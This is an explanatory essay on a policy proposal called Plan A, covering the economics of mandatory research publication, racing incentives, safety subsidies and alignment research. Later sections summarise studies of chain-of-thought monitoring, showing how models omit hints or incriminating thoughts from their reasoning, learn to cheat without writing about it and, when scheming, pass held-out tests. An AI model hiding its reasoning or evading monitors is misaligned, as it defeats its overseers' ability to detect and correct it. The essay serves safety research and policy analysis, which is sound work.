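| One month | $83 million | Even certain success loses money |

As publishing shortens the lead a company gets from a new algorithm, companies abandon the riskiest projects first. This suits Plan A, which is most concerned about new kinds of AI, because trying to develop them is risky. Small improvements to an existing design are cheap and fairly reliable, so companies would probably continue to make them.

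Total Research Transparency would make most leads very short. Competitors could read about a promising experiment while it was still running and start their own training runs before the company that ran it had a product to sell. They would still have to spot the experiment among thousands of others, understand it and find the chips to use the method, which might take weeks.

The deterrent weakens as AI becomes more profitable. If exclusive use of the same discovery earned $10 billion a year, a lead of less than four days would cover the cost of finding it. Plan A expects AI to transform the economy during the 2030s, so even a brief lead could become very valuable just as AI becomes more dangerous.

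### Why some investment would survive

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), lists several reasons for a company to keep paying for research that its competitors can read. Staff who do original research are better at understanding and copying other people's. Copying takes time, so being first is valuable even without secrecy. A company may also own something that the discovery makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to reach ore in its own mines and profits even if every other mining company uses the same technique.

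The equivalent for an AI company is a large stock of chips or a large number of customers. One of Plan A's authors also expects companies to keep some interest in improving AI for everyone, because better AI makes the whole industry bigger. If a published method raises the industry's profits by M a year for T years, and the company receives a share s of the increase, its profit becomes:

R × L + s × M × T − C

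Suppose the discovery with a one-month lead also raises the industry's profits by $200 million a year. A company with a 10% share gets another $20 million in the first year, which turns its $17 million loss into a $3 million gain. A company with a 40% share gets $80 million a year and recovers the full cost in 15 months, even without a lead.

Publication would therefore discourage investment more at small companies than at large ones. Hardware scaling also weakens this effect, because a company with a hundred times as many chips gains more from any method that makes chips more productive. Competition strengthens it, because if every company adopts a cheaper method and cuts its prices, customers get most of the benefit and the industry's profits may hardly rise.

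### A model in which publication ends the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks a related question: how fast would companies choose to go if none of them could get ahead? In this economic model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but a company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total risk by more than:

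N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ is how much a month's lead raises a company's chance of winning it. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

If every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so the 7.5% disappears. Each company's research also moves all three forward, so each takes account of all the danger it adds, rather than only a third as in a secret race. This reduces the remaining 0.75% to 0.25%. The companies then slow down as much as if they had agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly.

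| | Compute spent on capability research | Time from automated coding to AI better than all human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate research, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These results come from an illustrative model. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the racing companies spend half their compute on research. The model does not include revenue from customers during the race, so it omits some reasons to keep investing. It also assumes that the companies fully understand the danger and expect to lose everything in a catastrophe.

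Gan warns that in practice, publication would fall short of the ideal because companies would publish late, keep some research private and help foreign competitors. A short delay matters little in the model. A one-month lead over two equal competitors raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to only 35%, while a one-year lead raises it to 55%.

The secrecy of the weights matters more. Gan's companies all reach each level of capability together, but under Plan A a company with more chips could train a better model from the same public code. Companies would still compete, mainly by buying chips, so the brake would be much weaker than the one in the table. Plan A does, however, favor competition over chips rather than over algorithms.

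Bostrom concluded that if openness keeps companies close together but one can still win, each has less time to spare for safety. Thomas Larsen similarly said on the Reserve podcast that if American companies published everything without a deal, they would give up their lead for nothing and make the race closer. Publication seems most likely to reduce the pressure to race when every company publishes nearly everything.

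### Evidence from patents and AI companies

Outside AI, much of the evidence on disclosure comes from patents. An inventor who gets a patent must publish the invention but can stop others from using it for years. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed research managers at American manufacturers in 1994 and found that most industries relied more on secrecy and on being first than on patents. Total Research Transparency would remove most of AI companies' secrecy and shorten the lead they get from being first, so the survey supports the view that transparency would hurt their returns.

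Two studies of changes in the patent rules suggest that disclosure also helps research. During the Second World War, the US government ordered thousands of inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields and that the secrecy held back inventions that would have built on the hidden ones. A 1999 law then required most American patent applications to become public 18 months after filing, often well before the patent was granted. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions and found that other inventors built on the American ones sooner and more often after the change. Companies that the law affected more also increased their research spending.

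This is evidence that more disclosure doesn't always mean less investment. But the inventors in the 1999 case could still get patents, so they shared their knowledge without losing the right to profit from it. Plan A would make companies share their knowledge and let competitors use it immediately. Other AI researchers would probably still benefit from the disclosure, but spending may not rise as it did in the 1999 case.

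AI companies have tried both publishing their research and keeping it secret. When Bostrom wrote in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the companies kept investing. As models became more valuable, the leading developers became much more secretive. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of why companies release their AI, finds that sharing becomes less attractive as the gap in quality widens. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the choice as strategic, depending on a company's business model and on pressure from regulators.

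The companies in the early record chose what to publish and could stop whenever it became too expensive. Their continued investment shows that some openness can be profitable, but not that they would have kept investing if a government had made them publish everything.

### Whether sharing would speed research up

Nevin Freeman, who runs Reserve and hosts its podcast, told Dean and Larsen that publication might make algorithms improve faster unless governments banned particular lines of research. AI companies would still have plenty of money, and their best researchers enjoy finding new methods and may be motivated more by public credit for a discovery than by a secret success. Freeman suspected that DeepMind published so many papers in its early years because good researchers would not have joined otherwise. Bostrom makes the same point about young researchers, who gain most from showing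 what they can do.

Dean found this plausible and called it a good answer to people who fear that publication would stop progress. In the same exchange, he conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. He also expected regulators to find it extremely hard to set the right pace, because they would have to judge the safety of each new method and consider how many secret projects might exist and how much longer the deal was likely to last.

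A critic who wanted to restrict publication went further, arguing that the vast majority of technical progress over the past 200 years came from people freely giving away their insights. The critic offered no measurements, and the claim is probably too strong, since many important inventions came from companies that expected to profit from them. But sharing does prevent wasted work, and a simple calculation shows how much that could matter.

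Suppose three equal companies each run 100 experiments in secret. Each learns from its own 100. If they publish the results and avoid repeating each other's work, each learns from 300. They could then cut their spending by two-thirds and still learn as much as before. In Gan's model, four times as much research only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, the three companies would have to cut spending by about 92% to halve the pace:

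(3 × 0.083)^0.5 ≈ 0.5

The real gain from sharing would be smaller, because employees who change jobs already carry ideas between companies and researchers often need to repeat an experiment to trust its result. Even so, investment could fall a lot without slowing algorithms much. Gan's results for publication omit the gain from sharing, because the calculation uses the companies' average research effort instead of their total.

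Séb Krier, an AI company employee who used to work for the British government, made the opposite objection, that forced disclosure would reduce the incentive to innovate. Plan A agreed that it would and welcomed the effect. If Freeman is right, the effect may be too small to support either side's argument.

### Research that only its owner can use

Companies could also shift their research toward improvements that depend on training data, since most of that data would stay in the closed database. In the earlier example, a company that could protect its discovery this way would get its one-year lead back.

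Plan A's regulators would encourage part of this shift, to keep methods away from covert projects. But the shift would weaken the two main benefits of publication. Companies would again have something to race for, and outsiders would find it harder to see why a model had become more capable or what values it had learned. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the authors acknowledged that people could fully audit the closed data only by having AIs read it for them.

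Some companies would probably resist the rule. The METR evaluator wrote that it would force the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and expected governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. A reader of the reply to Krier predicted that AI companies would use their influence with governments to obstruct or get around the rule. A Plan A co-author answered that the plan could work with weaker forms of transparency. Under those weaker forms, however, companies would keep more of their incentive to race.

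Governments might have to compensate companies for their losses. One author has also suggested making companies publish their methods as patents, so that everyone could study them but competitors could not use them for a while. This would preserve most of the public scrutiny and might reduce the industry's opposition. But it would also restore the reward for finding new algorithms, which Plan A is meant to reduce.

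### Who would pay for safety research

A company that must share its safety methods also has less reason to develop them. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $60 million to each of three companies. The method is worth developing because the total benefit is $180 million, but a company that pays for it alone loses $40 million. Each would rather wait for another to develop it, which economists call the free-rider problem.

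Publishing algorithms may affect investment in safety research less than in capability research, because AI companies already publish a good deal of their safety work. Investment would fall most for safety methods that also improve a product, such as ways to make a model more reliable, because companies now have a commercial reason to develop them and keep them secret.

The essay defending Plan A proposes large government subsidies for alignment research. In the example, a payment of just over $40 million would persuade one company to develop the method, and all three would then benefit. The essay also suggests temporary patents on safety methods, which would let the company that developed a method deploy more capable models than its competitors for a period that regulators could vary from case to case. If that privilege earned the company $1 billion a year, it would recover the cost of a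 $100 million method in about five weeks.

A drawback of temporary patents is that they would reward safety work with permission to get ahead in capability. If a patent also stopped competitors from using the method, their models would be less safe until it expired. Regulators could avoid this by letting everyone use the method immediately and giving only its developer permission to get ahead. Both subsidies and patents would give companies a reason to describe capability research as safety research, so regulators would need enough expertise to tell the difference.

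Gan's model suggests that putting more compute into safety would work better alongside a limit on speed. When every company in the secret race has to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 75%.

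Subsidies would not solve every incentive problem. Plan A's transparency proposal warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests that might make them look bad because they could not hide the results. A company might publish a new way to make models more honest but not look hard for signs that its own model was lying. Governments could reduce this problem by giving some of the subsidy to outside groups, which would have less to lose from finding something alarming.

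## Can alignment advance without better algorithms?

One of Plan A's authors conceded that solving alignment probably brings some algorithmic progress, but how much remained an open question. Plan A allows for little such progress. By the earlier calculation, regulators would have to hold algorithmic gains to about 19% a year for 90% of progress to come from compute. Whether alignment research fits within that limit depends on what the researchers do.

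Some alignment researchers study existing models. Interpretability researchers trace the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers, and evaluators test how it behaves. Other alignment researchers invent new training methods, which often make a model more useful as well as better behaved. Developers can also make AI safer by using extra compute with familiar methods, for instance by having several AIs check each answer.

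Of the kinds of alignment research, studying existing models probably adds least to capability, but it can still add something. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described small circuits in transformers that recognise an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues drew on this interpretability research, using a test of the same skill to design H3, a language model component meant to process long texts faster than a transformer does.

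### Training from human feedback

The best-known case of a safety method that also made AI more useful is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, so it might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions instead of following it.

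The team hired about 40 people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The team trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The additional training for the largest InstructGPT took about 2% as much compute as training GPT-3. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when its answer was supposed to come only from a given text.

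If this counted as a 135-fold gain in efficiency, it would use up about 28 years of a 19% annual limit. That greatly overstates the gain in capability, because the small model was better than GPT-3 at giving people what they had asked for but didn't know more. Scores on some standard tests fell, and the team had to mix in some of the original kind of training to recover most of the loss.

But the research also had an enormous commercial effect, because OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released later in 2022. A regulator deciding whether the research was alignment or capability work would have had to choose between allowing one of the most profitable advances in the industry and leaving the public with less honest models.

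### Do safety and capability rise together?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this overlap in the tests researchers use to measure safety. They combined the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests into a single score for each model. They then calculated how closely these scores tracked the models' results on each safety test.

Scores on many popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose closely with models' general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Scores on other tests had little connection to capability or fell as it rose. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they had more of that knowledge.

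Researchers can allow for the overlap by comparing a model's safety score S with the score Ŝ(c) that they would expect from a typical model of the same capability c:

safety gain = S − Ŝ(c)

Suppose a new method raises a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70 but also makes the model more capable. If models usually score 60 at the old capability level and 68 at the new one, only two of the ten points are a safety gain. Any method that raised capability equally, including a larger training run, would probably have produced the other eight. If capability rose through hardware scaling, alignment researchers would therefore be most useful working on problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable.

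Later research on readable reasoning suggests that the relationship also depends on how developers train the model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can make reasoning easier to monitor even when developers aren't aiming for that. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over what appears in its written reasoning, which could allow it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Regulators therefore could not safely assume that more reinforcement learning would make models either easier or harder to monitor.

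### How much the written reasoning reveals

The ban on neuralese, Plan A's main example of a safety tax, is worthwhile only if written reasoning shows people what a model is doing. There is good reason to expect that it often does. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation in a single step. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, as a person does with long division, so the text is part of the calculation.

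Models can still leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

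Those figures are low partly because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When models had to write out their reasoning to succeed, they could rarely hide what they were doing without a lot of help. Written reasoning therefore seems better at exposing a complicated plan than a simple bias.

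Researchers at OpenAI tested this more broadly in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. In some tests they changed a model's instructions and checked whether a monitor, which was another AI, could detect the effect from the reasoning. In others, they used problems with a known method of solution and checked whether the reasoning showed that method. They also asked the monitor to predict facts about the output, such as whether a model had cheated on a programming test. They scored the results with a measure called g-mean²:

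g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25, and one that gets 90% right in both groups scores 0.81. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. It also found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

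Even a score of 0.81 would leave a lot of work. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks. A monitor that is right 90% of the time would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 9,990 tasks in which the AI did nothing wrong. If a second, equally accurate monitor checked only the flagged tasks and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the false alarms to 999 and still catch 81 real cases. Developers can use extra compute to run such checks, but two monitors with the same blind spot would miss the same misbehavior.

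### Whether companies have kept it readable

In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called AI models' written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile aid to safety. The researchers asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect this reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the paper.

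Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its model card reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Safety researchers said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Ryan Greenblatt said that if a news report about Astra's design was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

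The reported design is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This lets it do more of a calculation without writing out the steps. Earlier in the year, OpenAI was one of four companies that told METR they did not use neuralese designs. A looped transformer may fall between neuralese and non-neuralese designs, since it still writes out some reasoning, and a regulator would have to decide how much hidden calculation to allow. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that preserving readable reasoning remained a core goal of its research, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

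Companies have also damaged or risked damaging this safeguard by mistake. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that when developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to cheat without writing about it. Many companies therefore said they would avoid putting too much training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that several of them accidentally trained on it anyway.

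OpenAI investigated cases where it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy of avoiding such training. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidents had caused. Under Plan A, outsiders could have checked the training code, perhaps before the training finished.

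### What a safety tax can buy

Companies can also lose the ability to read their models' reasoning even if they make no mistakes and adopt no new designs. OpenAI's November 2026 study found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and more unwritten reasoning.

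This is a problem for Plan A because larger training runs also lower perplexity. As an invented example, suppose a model can silently complete tasks that take a person four minutes, and that this length doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. After a 10,000-fold increase, the model could silently complete tasks that take a person about an hour. Even under a ban on neuralese, it could then plan something complicated out of sight.

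Software scaling would have the same problem, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. Some new designs further increase a model's ability to reason silently, and a company that reaches the same perplexity with more chips and an old design avoids that increase. Hardware scaling therefore keeps some of its safety advantage, but less than the simple contrast between written reasoning and neuralese suggests.

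How developers use the extra compute also matters. Davidson imagined using it for massive models with readable reasoning, but developers could instead use it to run smaller models that reason at length. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that such a model could match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needed more compute overall to run.

A government that wanted readable reasoning might therefore limit the size of training runs and let companies use most of their new chips to run models for longer. That would change Plan A considerably, since larger training runs are meant to supply most of its progress. Running models for longer would also reach a limit if some tasks were too hard for the smaller model however long it reasoned. The experiment used models from 2025, so nobody knows where that limit would be for AI as able as the best human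 experts.

Better algorithms might make reasoning readable again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The measure they use is mutual information. For a request x, reasoning r and output y, it is the average of:

log₂ [p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)]

The numerator is the probability of the output for someone who has read the reasoning, and the denominator is its probability for someone who has not. If reading the reasoning raises that probability from 10% to 80%, the reasoning provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

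The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids directly rewarding the model for fooling one. Bakker and Anwar's team tested it on three models after researchers had deliberately made their reasoning harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from unaltered models. The results are encouraging, although a model's reasoning can predict its behavior without revealing why it behaves that way.

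A complete freeze on algorithms would rule out this method along with the dangerous ones. Plan A's regulators could approve the method, and publishing it would do little to help a secret project unless it also made models more capable.

### Will the findings carry over?

Plan A warns that safety research done before the transformer would have been largely useless afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the plan itself. If governments halt algorithmic progress for a decade, researchers may learn to align one kind of AI and then have to start again with the next.

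Past research gives some reason to think alignment can advance without better algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train InstructGPT, a language model with a very different design and purpose.

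Chain-of-thought monitoring can't carry over to a model that reasons in neuralese, because there would be no text to read. A detailed map of one model's circuits may also be useless for a model with a different design. The methods that carry over best may therefore be training methods, which are also the most likely to raise capability. That would complicate a plan to produce lasting safety research without advancing algorithms.

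Findings may fail to carry over even between two models of the same kind. Researchers especially want to study scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims so that people's tests give the wrong result. A real schemer would try not to be caught, so researchers often study a stand-in. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough working notes by two researchers, describes several kinds:

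- A model that researchers have trained to act as they imagine a schemer would. It may be so unlike a real one that the results barely apply.
- A model that became a schemer in an artificial training process. Its scheming is real, but its history is unlike that of a commercial model.
- A model with a harmless habit of the same shape, such as giving conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Researchers could make many of these and see which treatments work on most of them.

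The notes also suggest keeping some tests out of training to check whether the model's good behaviour extends to situations it was not trained on. This is a sensible way to catch ordinary errors, but a scheming model that recognised the tests could pass them all.

Plan A would leave the jump to neuralese to very capable AI that reasons in words, once people trusted that AI, while Davidson would have people begin sooner with weaker AI. He thinks aligned AI might be able to enforce a permanent ban on neuralese, but he worries that the ban would be unstable.

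Plan A's order is better if more capable AI helpers do better alignment research, but they might not. According to the notes, the ability most likely to delay a handover to AI is hard-to-check conceptual work, such as AI safety and philosophy. An AI could excel at programming and mathematics, where it can practise on problems with known answers, and still produce a plausible but mistaken theory of how to align neuralese. If nobody knew how to test for the mistake, years of extra compute would not reveal it.

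Governments could reduce the risk by allowing researchers to build small neuralese models in guarded data centres and study them before anyone depended on the new design. But an alignment method that worked on a small model might fail on a large one, and Total Research Transparency would make the recipe for neuralese public along with the safety findings.

### Alignment as a theoretical problem

Some people doubt that experiments on current AI will solve alignment. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter contrasted the leading AI companies with theorists such as Steven Byrnes, John Wentworth and the researchers at MIRI. The commenter called compute "basically useless" for the theorists' work and expected it to remain so for a few more decades before becoming necessary. If that is right, new chips would help only the companies, and it would be better for the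 world to have as little compute as possible.

Another participant suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If that is roughly true, a ten-year deal is far too short for human theorists to solve alignment, and a safety tax would go toward improving methods that were never going to work on a superintelligence.

The theorists have good reason to distrust experiments, since tests on a weak AI can't show what a much stronger one would do once it no longer needed people's approval. But without experiments, they have few ways to discover that a theory is wrong. They also say their progress has been slow. In 2024, MIRI made policy its main priority because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

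Theoretical alignment research also overlaps with capability research, because someone who understood exactly how a mind forms its aims might see how to build a more capable one. Partly for this reason, MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. Plan A's publication rule could therefore make theoretical research dangerous, and the plan's chips would do little to help it. Theory fits better with a long halt in which theorists may keep some results private, although outsiders would then find it harder to spot their mistakes.

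### Telling safety research from capability research

To decide which methods to allow in large training runs, Plan A's regulators could train two models with the same compute, one with the new method and one without, and compare their safety and capability. They could learn more from this than from a company's description of the method's purpose, which they could not rely on.

That comparison would often give a mixed answer, and small gains add up. If n approved methods each improve efficiency by a share g, the total improvement is:

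(1 + g)ⁿ

If g is 1%, regulators could approve 17 methods a year without exceeding the 19% limit. If g is 5%, they could approve three, and if g is 10%, only one. They would also have to measure a 1% gain accurately, which would be hard because some methods that make almost no difference in a small test improve efficiency much more in a large run.

Training AIs to do safety research would be one of the hardest cases, because Plan A depends on it. According to the roadmap notes, a decent share of these improvements might be undesirable on balance, because they could raise other capabilities too, especially if developers made them public. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites research that supports this concern. One study found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in other subjects more than training on worked examples did. Another found that the benefit was uneven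 and that rarer tasks needed extra training data. A company that trained an AI only for alignment research might therefore also make it better at other research, though perhaps not in every field.

Nobody has counted how often safety and capability would conflict in practice. Regulators could usually approve studies of existing models and watch for the occasional result that suggested a new design. Using extra compute to improve safety would raise few questions about algorithms, because the methods are already known. Most of the hard decisions would concern new training methods, many of which would probably affect both safety and capability. A typical dilemma would be a design that was easier to interpret but also learned from less data.

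Regulators could avoid some all-or-nothing decisions by limiting where companies use a method. They might allow it in guarded AIs that do alignment research but not in commercial products. This would preserve much of the safety benefit, although people running a covert project could still read about the method and ignore the limits.

Slow testing and regulation would be another difficulty. In the commenter's imagined scenario about an Indian company's ambiguous training data, rivals copy the technique. A month later, interpretability tests suggest that the data may have made models more inclined to scheme. The American regulator needs another month to reach the president, who is busy with other disputes, and companies scale up the technique in the meantime. Better tests would help only if regulators required them before large training runs and could stop a run when the result was unclear.

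### Giving more researchers access

Governments could speed up alignment research without new algorithms by letting more people study the best models. In 2026, only a small share of the people who could do this work had access to the latest models and evidence. Most of the rest worked at universities, nonprofits or companies that trailed the leaders. Plan A would open its research data centres to all of them.

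Companies have taken some steps in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In April, OpenAI released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests and code for calculating g-mean², so outsiders can now run many of the same tests on other companies' models (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

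Outside evaluators still have narrow access to AI companies. The METR evaluator who wrote for Planned Obsolescence could not ask companies open questions, such as how they trained their models. For three weeks during one exercise inside a company, a single METR employee could not tell even their own manager how it was going. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the evaluation of monitorability into a report to the EU's AI Office. A report to one office is much less than Plan A's public database, but it doesn't require a treaty.

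Companies could also share a few important measurements without opening their data centres. draganover wants every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks they can complete without written reasoning. Governments could use those figures to estimate how far training could scale before models could do dangerous work without writing out their reasoning, and to set a limit before companies reached that point.
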